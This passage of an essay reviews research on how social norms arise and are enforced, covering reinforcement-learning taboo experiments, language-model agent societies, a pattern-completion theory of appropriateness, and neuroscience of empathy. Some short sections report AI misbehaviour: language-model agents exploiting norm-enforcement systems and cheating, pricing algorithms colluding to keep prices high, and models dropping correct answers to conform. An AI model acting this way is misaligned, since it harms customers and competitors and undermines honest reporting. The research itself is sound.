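These changes are modest, and the first readers were already somewhat inclined to see a ban. Better evidence comes from a version in which Glerks merely found the berries "icky", where the "forbidden" rating rose by 0.64 points per generation, compared with 0.24 in the main study. People whose message contained only an instruction rated the act 1.25 points more forbidden than people whose message also gave a reason. In another version, the berries were unsafe only for a different group, the Hibbles, yet by the fourth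 generation 44 per cent of messages simply told Glerks not to eat them.

Bans were also fairly stable. When the original text said that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries, the fourth generation still rated "forbidden" at 4.93 on average, and some participants had begun to warn of a danger nobody had mentioned to them.

All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States judging an imaginary community. Nobody was tempted by the berries or had to punish anyone. The study therefore explains how people could come to believe in a rule, but not why they would take the trouble to enforce it.

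### The cost of enforcement

Suppose each misuse of the mug annoys each of the ten people in the office by 0.3 points, and a frown prevents one misuse but causes the person who frowns 1 point of awkwardness. The frown spares the group 3 points of annoyance. Only 0.3 of that goes to the person who frowns, who ends up 0.7 points worse off, so everyone would prefer somebody else to do it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tests language models on the same problem. Agents could join a group whose members pay to reward or punish one another, but an agent may do best by letting others pay. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less than some models without reasoning training.

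Punishers can lose even more if the agents they punish retaliate, although language models may be less prone to do so. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

A group could also punish members who fail to punish, but this also burdens whoever does it. Rules about how to enforce rules are called metanorms, and they vary a great deal between societies. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* takes this variation as a sign that people can learn metanorms.

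### Practice with a pointless rule

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied how a group learns to enforce and obey a rule when agents receive rewards for punishing. Each population had 12 agents, and 8 at a time looked for berries in a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps. Each agent had its own neural network, which started with random weights and learned through reinforcement learning.

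A berry was worth 4 points. One of the 24 berry colours was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent began to get only 1 point for each further berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it had little chance of learning which one had caused the drop.

Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Anyone who hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, but the group still lost 20 points each time.

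In populations with no taboos, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. In populations with a taboo on that berry, agents did learn to avoid it, because the punishment came sooner than the poison took effect. A third set of populations had this taboo and a second one on a harmless berry, which the researchers call a "silly rule". Agents in these populations learned to avoid the poison faster, and for a period in the middle of training they earned the most, even after subtracting their losses from the extra punishment.

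The order in which agents learned explains this result. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became good at hitting marked ones, and only after that learned to avoid taboo berries. Hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, but agents must learn to recognise each taboo berry separately. The silly rule gave agents more practice at hitting marked agents, and better enforcement then made both taboos easier to learn.

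The researchers checked this by putting single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents that had trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and more likely to avoid the poison. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison worked. The benefit tended to grow with more players and harder learning problems, though not steadily. A pointless rule might therefore help a group whose important rules are hard to learn, but it would waste effort where everyone can see the danger.

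### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents choose the taboos, which the researchers had chosen in Köster's world. Whenever an agent had another within range of its beam, it could zap the other agent or hold fire. The system recorded a zap as disapproval and holding fire as approval, and showed all these events to every agent, much as gossip might spread them.

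Each agent used the records to train a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability p that the group would disapprove. The agent then received an extra reward:

+α for a zap when p ≥ 0.5

−β for a zap when p < 0.5

0 for holding fire

In the main game, the reward α was 0.2 and the penalty β was 0.4. An agent that put the probability of disapproval at 0.7 earned 0.2 by zapping, but would have lost 0.4 if it had put the probability at 0.3. The formula doesn't specify which acts are wrong, so the content of the norm has to come from the group.

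Sixteen agents played this game in a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so everyone gained if the group planted a single colour. Half the agents got 2 points for a red berry and half got 2 for a green one, while every other berry was worth 1. Planting took time away from eating. Agents took on the colour they had last planted and tended to turn grey after eating, which made free-riders easy to spot.

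Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier filled more than half the field with one colour on average, and they earned more than groups of ordinary learners. They zapped about as often as the ordinary learners, so the gain came from whom they zapped. The process seems to have started with chance patterns in the early zapping, which the classifiers picked up and the extra reward then strengthened. The method also worked in a second game, where agents had to agree which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

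Keeping a norm going was harder. The researchers had to stop training the classifiers at a fixed point, because otherwise the group's earnings rose and then fell. One possible reason is that once a norm succeeds and nobody plants the wrong colour, there are no more sanctions to learn from, and the network may forget that the colour was wrong. Speech could solve this problem, since the people in Partington's chains learned a ban without seeing anyone break it.

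The model does badly on the data test as an account of people, because most of the learning took up to 100 million steps. It also gives every agent a complete record of sanctions. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed did worse, but still better than ordinary learners.

### Societies of language models

A norm that appears among language models may come from their training text. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave some agents in a simulated town personal norms and an interest in spreading them. The other agents picked up norms from conversation and observation, checked them against the norms they already held, and planned accordingly. In every run, all the agents came to accept some of the norms, and conflicts almost disappeared. One smoker accepted "no smoking indoors" and later reminded someone else of it.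 But that norm is common in training text, and the program instructed agents to look for norms, so the experiment shows how a norm can spread after someone has supplied it.

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm that belongs to the group. First, behaviour should become more uniform. Second, the uniformity should disappear when agents can no longer affect anything the others care about, unless the group has already internalised the norm. Third, repeated runs should settle on different behaviours. They apply the tests to an experiment in which a language model reads a scripted conversation and often abandons its correct answer to agree with a unanimous majority. The majority consists of lines of text that can't react to the model, so no group is maintaining this conformity. The model has probably copied it from communities of people who did maintain it.

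An arbitrary convention is a better candidate, because agents can't learn from training text which one a particular group will adopt. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings. The populations reliably settled on a shared name, which differed between runs. This is a norm by Anagnou and Salge's tests, although agents whose names don't match just lose points and don't disapprove of each other.

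Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise a coordination game from their training and reproduce its well-known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that models questioned about the game assumed they had a single partner. A model recommended sticking with the first name that worked, which would leave different pairs using different names. Small groups of agents that always used a new name could also overturn an established one, which would not have happened if the other agents had been following a memorised script.

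This is a good answer to the objection that the models are reciting, but training can also influence the result by giving them slight preferences for certain words. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 follow-up in which interaction amplified these preferences. Above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above this threshold, the outcome depends on the model's preferences rather than the group's history.

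### Who supplies the rewards?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the researchers supplied the rewards that kept the norm stable. Köster's agents gained 15 points for each correct punishment, Vinitsky's received a bonus for punishing in line with the group, and those in the naming game were prompted to maximise their points. Anagnou and Salge argue that the results follow largely from such payoffs. The experiments show that agents can sustain a norm when they have a reason to, but they don't show what reasons agents would have outside the laboratory.

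Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown punishment would evolve. They claim only that agents learn to punish faster when more rules give them practice. They also suggest two possible sources of the reward for punishing in human groups. Victims may reward people who help them retaliate, or people may have a slight tendency to punish whatever others punish, backed by sanctions against those who don't. Vinitsky's bonus builds in a similar tendency. The general dislike of unfamiliar behaviour that Heyes describes would be a simpler source, but none of these simulations tests that idea.

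Some agents have learned to punish others without being directly rewarded for it. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge discuss, reinforcement-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

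Payoffs also don't fully determine what language models do. In a game where 12 agents could donate to one another, cooperation rose over ten generations among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o, although both groups had the same instructions. These are old models, but the contrast suggests that differences in their training affected how they played.

A 2026 study by Bito and colleagues gives a hint of what that might be. Models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer and no points at stake. Five of the six models conformed more when others could hold their vote against them, for example because the ballot was named or the vote would count in a performance review. Anagnou and Salge suggest placing such models among agents that really can react, to see whether a norm forms without a payoff from the experimenter. Another response to the objection,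 described in the next section, is to explain norms without any rewards.

### Harmful norms

The pricing algorithms' norm would help sellers and harm their customers. These mechanisms do not favour norms that benefit everyone. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other effects. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* gives norms about gender roles as an example of norms that do not always benefit society.

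Some groups of agents in Vinitsky's study settled on planting blue berries, although every agent preferred either red or green. An agent that prefers red may still do better by planting blue once the others punish anyone who plants red. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might learn only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

Their classifier could also mistake tolerance for support. It counts an agent that dislikes blue but leaves blue planters alone as approving of them. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that people often follow norms they don't endorse. A machine that learned from their behaviour might help enforce a rule that most of them would prefer to drop.

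In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or told to do so. Systems designed with this risk in mind resisted exploitation in three simulated environments. In another experiment, where prompts made agents bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with almost all agents cheating, and agents that punished the cheats were punished themselves.

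Harmful norms can still change. Partington and colleagues think that a norm is easier to overturn once people have forgotten its purpose. This helps when a food taboo has outlived the shortage that justified it, but it is dangerous when the norm protected democratic institutions. A determined minority can also shift a convention. The minority needed is between 10 and 40 per cent of the population in theoretical models, and as low as 0.3 per cent in some real-world estimates. A norm like price-fixing may require a larger minority, because the sellers who enforce it also profit from it. Agents in the naming game, by contrast, lose nothing by using a new name once everyone else does.

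## Can appropriate behaviour come from completing patterns?

In most simulations of how norms arise, researchers must decide how many points a punishment or a matching choice is worth. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues try to explain norms without such numbers in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They propose that people act by predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like theirs, and then doing it. Much the same group, mostly at Google DeepMind, developed the idea further in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026).

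The basic operation in the theory is predictive pattern completion, which a language model does whenever it continues a text. According to the theory, each person has something like a language model in the brain, already trained on the language and customs of a society. Alice is like an actor playing the part of Alice. The actor predicts what Alice will do next, and that prediction becomes her action. On this account, the newcomer leaves the blue mug alone because that is what new employees do, without weighing the frown she might get against having a cup of coffee.

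### From observation to action

At each moment the agent receives an observation o, expressed in words. The observation enters a workspace, a temporary collection of everything that bears on the decision, which then fills up one item at a time:

workspace = (o, z₁, z₂, …, z_K, a)

Each z is a short piece of text, such as a thought, a goal or a memory, and a is the action. The agent's predictive network, p, can supply an item by answering a question about what is already in the workspace:

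zₖ ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁))

Here φₖ turns the workspace into a prompt, for example by adding "What kind of situation is this?", and ~ means that the agent draws an answer at random according to the network's probabilities. Alternatively, the agent can search its memory M for whatever best matches a query q based on the workspace:

zₖ = the memory m in M with the highest similarity S(m, q)

When the workspace is full, the network completes it with an action. The agent then stores the whole sequence as a new memory.

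Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table, and the memories "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples" come to mind. When prompted for what Alice does next, the network will probably output that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the network will probably output that she eats the banana instead. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar, probably stronger, effect, and it would come to mind much more often than Bob's request.

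If the banana were a plate, Alice wouldn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network's weights already make "Alice eats the plate" very improbable. An extra question can also change what she does. If the network is first asked when her next meal is, and the retrieved memory is that there is a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing.

The agent never scores the outcomes. Alice's liking for apples is a sentence in the workspace, and it affects her action in the same way as the sentence about Bob does.

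The theory also treats sanctions as information. Seeing or hearing about a sanction s against an act a makes that act a less likely continuation:

P(a | context, s) < P(a | context)

If someone tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately, the remark changes the friend's idea of how a prime minister should behave. It does this without punishing anyone, because the prime minister can't hear it. The newcomer can likewise learn from seeing someone frown at her colleague. She doesn't need a separate update for other people's outcomes, as a reward learner does.

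### Two ways to decide

The questions that fill the workspace make up a decision procedure, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* contrasts two such procedures. In the first, the agent weighs consequences by asking what its options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. In the second, adapted from James March and Johan Olsen, the agent works out what fits its role by asking what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation.

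A newcomer who chose a mug by weighing consequences would estimate how likely each one was to draw a frown, much as in model-based choice. If she instead considered what suited her role as a newcomer in a shared kitchen, she would take a plain mug or ask someone.

The same network can follow either procedure, and it learns from its culture when to use each. The paper therefore claims that rationality is itself a norm. In some communities, people in certain roles are expected to weigh consequences. Economists learn to calculate expected value during their training, and journals reject papers that break the rules of expected utility theory. Managers who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may face criticism.

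The paper supports this with a study of Hadza bow makers, who supply most of their communities' meat by hunting with their bows. Even experts did not understand some of the trade-offs in a bow's design, and most explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught them. They were evidently not working out the physics of each bow, but they might still have learned from reward, since a model-free learner also repeats what has worked without knowing why. The study is therefore better evidence against explicit calculation than against learning from reward.

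### Rules in memory and rules in the weights

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state exactly (such as a law or a notice on the fridge), from implicit norms, which people can only recognise in examples (such as how close to stand to someone in conversation). Their model stores the two kinds in different places.

| | Explicit norm | Implicit norm |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model stores it | memory | the network's weights |
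| How it affects behaviour | the agent retrieves it into the workspace | it changes which actions seem likely |
| How the agent learns it | from a statement or a few events | from many repetitions |
| Proposed location in the brain | hippocampus | neocortex |

The division follows the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995. A brain has to learn new things quickly without losing what it already knows, and a single system would have trouble doing both. According to the theory, the hippocampus rapidly records particular episodes, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many episodes have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays episodes, gradually training the neocortex in a process called consolidation.

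Language models have a similar division. A few examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour immediately without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights, but slowly. Leibo and colleagues therefore model consolidation as further training of the network on what the agent has repeatedly retrieved and done.

Researchers can test this by deleting a memory from a simulated agent. If they delete "don't use the blue mug" before it is consolidated, the agent should start using the mug. If they delete it afterwards, the agent should keep avoiding the mug without being able to recall why. Similarly, people with damage to the hippocampus keep memories that were consolidated before the damage but can't form lasting new ones. This supports the division between two memory systems, but it doesn't show that those systems store predictions rather than values,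 because a brain could also consolidate a habit learned from reward.

The theory also predicts that argument will change explicit norms more easily than implicit ones. A person who feels obliged to give money to relieve distant poverty may reason that richer people give nothing, and stop feeling obliged. People find it much harder to talk themselves out of their sense of how close to stand to others, which changes only with repeated experience.

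### Five facts about norms

Leibo and colleagues want their theory to explain five facts about norms: they depend on context, their content is often arbitrary, people mostly follow them automatically, they can change quickly, and sanctions support them.

Context dependence is the easiest to explain, because everything in the workspace affects the prediction, including the agent's own role. There is also good evidence that text contains much of the necessary knowledge. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus, and had 555 Americans each rate some of them for appropriateness from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. The comparison somewhat favours the model,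 because it had to predict the average while participants gave their own opinions.

Some of the model's errors were large. For example, it rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. The errors of several newer models were correlated, which may mean that text leaves out some of what people learn by living among others. Models also do less well across cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. These shortcomings matter for anyone using a language model as a stand-in for the network in a person's head, but they don't refute the theory's account of people.

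The theory allows norms to be arbitrary because an agent can reproduce any precedent, useful or not. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 simulated residents of Los Angeles, all run by one language model using the role-based questions. The agents shopped in a market for five days. In one condition they also went on a date each day, where they saw something their partner was wearing and talked for 80 turns. Status goods made up 35 per cent of purchases when the agents went on dates and 21 per cent when they did not.

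The agents might already have associated Rolex watches with prestige, so the researchers repeated the experiment with invented brands. Status goods then made up 29 per cent of purchases with dates and 18 per cent without. High prices did not cause the demand, since the share increased to 48 per cent when the researchers stopped the prices of the real brands from rising. The invented goods, however, had names like "Auric Meridian Watch", and their prices and descriptions matched those of real luxury goods, so the model could have recognised them as luxuries from these cues.

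Agents had less to recognise in an experiment where they chose coloured banners for social media profiles. Contact with others moved agents with Los Angeles personas towards green and away from violet. Agents with personas from Kerala in India chose green more than 70 per cent of the time without contact, and more often with it. Cross and colleagues interpret this as two populations settling on different conventions. However, contact moved both groups towards green, and much of the difference between them existed before contact. The experiment is better evidence that social contact amplifies preferences the model already has than that a group can establish an arbitrary norm.

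According to the theory, behaviour is automatic when the chain of predictions behind it is short. Speaking quietly indoors takes one short, very probable completion. An unfamiliar problem may need many steps, which have to occupy the workspace one at a time. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the quick completion is that the ball costs 10 cents. Working through the steps gives the right answer, 5 cents.

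Here a single network produces both the quick and the slow answers that psychologists often attribute to two separate systems. Remembering a string of digits should leave the quick answers intact but disrupt the slow ones, because the digits keep returning to the workspace. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* cites a matching result from 2007, in which such a distraction removed people's rationalisations of their moral judgments but not the judgments themselves. This is good evidence that judging and justifying are different processes, but it doesn't distinguish implicit norms from habits learned through reward, which are also automatic.

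Norms can change quickly because each person who adopts a new behaviour adds a precedent to other people's memories. On the sixth day of one simulation, Cross and colleagues introduced influencers who called mainstream luxury goods inauthentic and praised either streetwear or "hipster" items. Demand for the praised goods rose sharply, but Chanel handbags kept their high prices. The agents still remembered earlier dates on which people had admired such things. Norms in the weights should change even more slowly, so the theory seems to predict that a society will revise its written rules faster than its sense of personal space.

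The theory explains sanctioning least well, because it includes sanctions in its definition of a norm. It calls behaviour normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning among strangers encourages it or discourages the alternative. A convention is a pattern people reproduce because of precedent. On this account, someone frowns at a misused mug because people like her frown at such things. This explains why an existing pattern of enforcement continues, even when the enforcer loses something by it, but not how the pattern began.

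### Can the theory do without reward?

Leibo and colleagues deliberately offer no account of origins. They start with adults who already know their culture, and they accept that their theory explains less about how culture arose or how children acquire it. They also take no side in the debate over whether people inherit a norm system. This is a reasonable limit for a theory of adult behaviour, but it leaves unexplained how a child could acquire such a network from the amount of language a child encounters.

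A more serious worry is that the theory may be compatible with any behaviour. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent's workspace could contain "The goal of game G is to maximize r" and a description of the current state of the game. A sufficiently powerful network would then predict the move that maximised r. They use this example to show that their theory can explain everything a reward theory can. But it also means that no set of choices could refute the theory, because any failure to maximise r could be due to a weak network or a mistake in the reasoning.

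Leibo and colleagues agree that pattern-completion and reward theories can both fit all the facts, but argue that pattern completion is simpler. Both need a network with common sense, but a reward theory also needs a reward function, which the modeller has to choose. Reward theories have particular trouble explaining where tastes come from. In the pattern-completion account, a woman who has often been happy while listening to folk music recalls those occasions, concludes that she is the kind of person who likes folk music, and chooses it again. A reward theory can describe this too, but it needs a further process that slowly changes her rewards. Leibo and colleagues compare such additions to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to keep the Earth at the centre of their models.

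The argument about tastes is good, but the claim to overall simplicity is weaker. A network with billions of weights contains a huge amount of information, even if it counts as a single mechanism in the theory. Developers also commonly use rewards to train language models to give better answers, so a simulation built on such a model can't show that reward is unnecessary. And an agent that can imitate a reward maximiser need not work as people do, since, as Hu and colleagues argued, systems can give the same answers through different computations. The theory's claims about process are easier to test, such as what should happen when researchers delete a memory or replace some of an agent's precedents.

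The theory is consistent with the fact that people respond to incentives. In a talk also called *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Leibo (2025) explains that "reward free" means only that the modeller doesn't have to write down a reward function. For example, the workspace can include the fact that an employee has been offered a bonus, and the network then predicts what such an employee would do.

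Physical pain is harder to explain this way. Leibo and colleagues say that people usually keep their hands out of fires because the network never predicts putting them in, and that much of this knowledge comes from other people. They also allow the world to encourage or discourage actions, as a fire's heat does. But something has to make heat discouraging to a person who has never heard of fire, and that something seems to work very much like a negative reward.

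Brain research raises a similar difficulty. Dopamine signals resemble the prediction errors of reinforcement learning, and some of the best-known recordings come from monkeys, which have no human culture to draw on. Leibo and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't immediately suggest a role for dopamine. They reply that it offers other useful interpretations, such as treating a poor choice as a failure either of general knowledge or of step-by-step reasoning. That may be helpful, but it doesn't explain the dopamine signals. They can point to other evidence, including recordings in which people listening to a podcast showed signs of predicting each word before they heard it. A brain could both predict words and learn from rewards, so neither finding rules out the other mechanism.

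### A norm that no text describes

Suppose an office decides that people must cross the kitchen only along its left-hand wall. No training text describes this norm, so a newcomer can't have it in her network's weights. The theory predicts that she will at first do whatever is usual in kitchens. She should then learn quickly from a few examples or a single explanation, and she should learn nearly as much from seeing someone else frowned at as from being frowned at herself. While the norm is only in her memory, she should forget it when distracted and take her usual route. After many repetitions she should follow it without thinking.

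The results with invented brands suggest that language-model agents can pick up new conventions from one another. But Li and colleagues found that language models facing arbitrary norms learned mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiment could not test consolidation. Researchers could test it by training an agent's network on its memories of the kitchen, deleting those memories, and checking whether the agent still keeps to the left.

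## Why would an agent care what others feel or think of it?

An agent can recognise that someone is hungry, and predict that a kind person would share some food, without having any motive to share. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) demonstrates this with two simulated animals. One, the possessor, can eat food or pass it to a partner that can't reach any. Each animal's energy is either high or low. Food makes it high, and it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each step without food.

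The possessor's values come from the needs of its body. It has a drive D, which measures how far its energy is from where it should be, and it earns a reward when the drive falls:

r = β(D_before − D_after)

D is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and we can set the scaling constant β to 1. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor eats, its energy stays high and the reward is 0. If it passes the food, its own energy may drop, so its expected reward is −0.1 × 2.95, or about −0.3. It therefore does best to eat, even if it can see that its partner is starving. In training, possessors that could see the partner's energy did no better at keeping both animals alive than those that couldn't.

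Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

Passing the food now gives the possessor relief worth 0.5 × 2.95, or about 1.5, which leaves a gain of about 1.2 after subtracting the risk to its own energy. Possessors with this coupling learned to share, and both animals stayed alive. Those that could also see the partner's energy gave food mostly when the partner needed it, while the others gave it indiscriminately. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. In this simulation, only affective empathy motivated the possessor to help, though cognitive empathy improved the timing.

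### The symbol grounding problem

The simulation feeds the partner's energy directly into the possessor's drive, but a person's brain has no direct connection to another person's body. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who specialises in the brain's algorithms, has been trying since 2019 to work out what mechanism people use instead.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, his main account of the problem, divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, acquires all its concepts from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that supply innate drives such as hunger. Connecting the two is difficult because the thought "he is in pain" is an unlabeled pattern of activity in the newcomer's cortex, and may be a different pattern in her colleague's. A genome can't contain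 the instruction "feel bad when this pattern occurs", because each person's pattern forms only through learning.

Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. It would arise even if the genome had unlimited room. It also rules out some simple theories of motivation, such as the idea that people have an innate desire for social status, because status is an abstract concept that each person has to learn.

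### A circuit for sympathy

Byrnes's solution begins with innate detectors in the brainstem that respond to other people's faces, voices and ways of walking. They are crude and sometimes respond to things that aren't people. When one fires, it switches on a signal in the steering part that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".

The next component is a set of predictors, which learn to anticipate the steering part's reactions from whatever the cortex is representing. Someone whose brainstem reacts to the sight of a spider soon feels nervous when she hears that one is behind her. Similarly, the person signal can come on when the newcomer thinks of a colleague who is at home. Other predictors learn from her own feelings. Each time she hurts herself, one of them strengthens the link between her concept of pain and the bodily reaction.

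The steering part also partly controls attention and when the predictors learn. If she is daydreaming about a concert when a spider appears, her attention jumps to the spider, so the predictors learn to associate her alarm with spiders rather than music.

Suppose her colleague scalds his hand on the kettle. Her face detector fires and the person signal comes on. Byrnes proposes that this signal draws her attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. Her concepts of bodily feeling then no longer have to match what she feels, so they settle on whatever fits her other thoughts, which are about him. The concept of pain becomes active, and the predictor that learned from her own pain responds to it. Because the person signal is on, the steering part treats the response as information about his feelings.

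The predictor must not learn during this moment. Suppose it puts his pain at 0.8 while her own hand is fine, so the correct value for her own pain is 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the ordinary update would lower the prediction to 0.64, and after ten such scenes it would be about 0.09. She would learn that other people's injuries don't hurt her, and her sympathy would disappear. In Byrnes's account, this doesn't happen because the predictor learns only while she attends to her own body.

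The circuit can read out only feelings. The steering part has built-in responses to pain or excitement, but not to a blue mug, so it can't react directly to what the colleague sees or believes. Theory of mind would still matter, because what she thinks the colleague believes affects what she thinks he feels.

The last step turns his feeling into a reward for her. Byrnes describes it as a circuit, but it amounts roughly to

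r = a × f × p

where p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, f runs from positive for a friend to negative for an enemy, and a is her momentary arousal, which reflects how much is at stake for her in dealing with this person. If p is −0.8, a is 0.5 and f is 1, his accident costs her 0.4. If he is an enemy and f is −1, she gains 0.4. The same circuit would thus produce both compassion and spite. Byrnes leaves open most of what determines f, though he suggests that people who bring good things into our lives drift towards the friendly end.

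### From sympathy to approval

The detectors respond especially strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns round or says hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about the newcomer. She is therefore most sensitive to other people's feelings when those feelings are likely to be about her, and she learns to want people to be pleased with her in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes four kinds of reward that the same circuit would produce.

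| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking of her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants them to be happy | Approval: she wants them to be happy with her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants them to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Strong sympathy and a strong desire for approval don't seem to go together in people, although we might expect them to if both come from one circuit. Byrnes suggests that the balance depends on what triggers the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but does react to eye contact will mostly learn to seek approval. He predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

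The desire for approval gives the newcomer a reason to follow norms. If her colleagues value a tidy kitchen, they will be pleased with her when she wipes the counter. This desire also makes her selective about whose norms she follows. Byrnes gives the example of 13-year-olds, who copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

She may wipe the counter even when she is alone, because the predictors respond to thoughts as well as sights. Imagining a colleague's approval produces a weaker version of the reward for getting it. Byrnes thinks most people do this constantly, often without noticing, and that the result is pride. The theory falls between the two accounts of norm psychology described earlier. The motive to comply develops from an innate circuit, as a nativist would expect, but the circuit is not specific to norms and contains no rules, which is closer to Heyes's position.

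### How strong is the evidence?

Byrnes is confident about the division between learning and steering, the innate detectors, and the predictors. He feels fairly good about the control of attention and the read-out of other people's feelings, though these ideas are newer. He trusts least the circuits for particular social instincts, which explain sympathy and approval, and calls them speculative and "oversimplified at best".

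Nobody has identified the neurons for the person signal or the friend–enemy variable. Byrnes suggests looking for them by tracing the outgoing connections of a known detector, such as the one for faces, and testing the neurons they reach, one group at a time. A complete map of the connections in a mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years, would also help.

Experiments with rats provide some indirect support. In a 2014 study, rats freed other rats from restraints only when friendly towards them, as we would expect if rats had a friend–enemy variable. But Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism could explain this: rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats might find the sound rewarding. He also knows of no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, so rats may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

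The theory has more trouble explaining why people enforce norms. Byrnes first proposed that people punish dishonesty, for example, to show their friends that they value honesty. A reader objected in an online discussion that this works only if the friends already see punishment as a sign of the punisher's values. Nobody could have learned to read it that way before anyone punished, so a desire for approval could sustain enforcement but not start it.

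Byrnes replied with a two-stage account. People first get angry for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. If two sisters want different dinners and their parents will buy only one, each makes the other's evening worse and starts to look a little like an enemy. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they dislike. After that, getting angry at a liar is a way to show others, even those the lie didn't harm, that one dislikes lying. The reader found this plausible if Byrnes could explain how the friend–enemy variable changes, which he admits he hasn't worked out. An explanation would help answer where the reward for punishing comes from, a question the simulations of norms left open.

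### Artificial agents with empathy

Yoshida and Man also tested whether an agent could learn to read its partner's needs instead of receiving them from the program. Each animal displayed an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied this inference to the partner's expression. This resembles Byrnes's use of predictors trained on one's own feelings.

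In a small grid world where the possessor had to carry the food, pairs survived for about 350 steps on average when the possessor could read the partner's need but didn't share it. With the coupling, they survived for about 2,150 steps, and for up to 2,800 when the possessor could also use the partner's state to choose its actions. Pairs with the coupling survived for more than 1,100 steps even when the possessor's decoder was untrained, which Yoshida and Man can't fully explain. The method also depends on both animals having the same link between feelings and expressions. A robot could not use its own body to learn what a person's frown means unless its designers had given it a similar face and similar feelings.

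Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built a more brainlike version. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a network whose units communicate in spikes, as neurons do. When the agent has an emotion, it also expresses that emotion outwardly and perceives its own expression. Connections between units that are active together grow stronger, so the agent's own emotion units later respond when it sees the same expression on someone else. Negative emotion suppresses the units that represent dopamine, which gives the agent a reason to relieve the other's distress.

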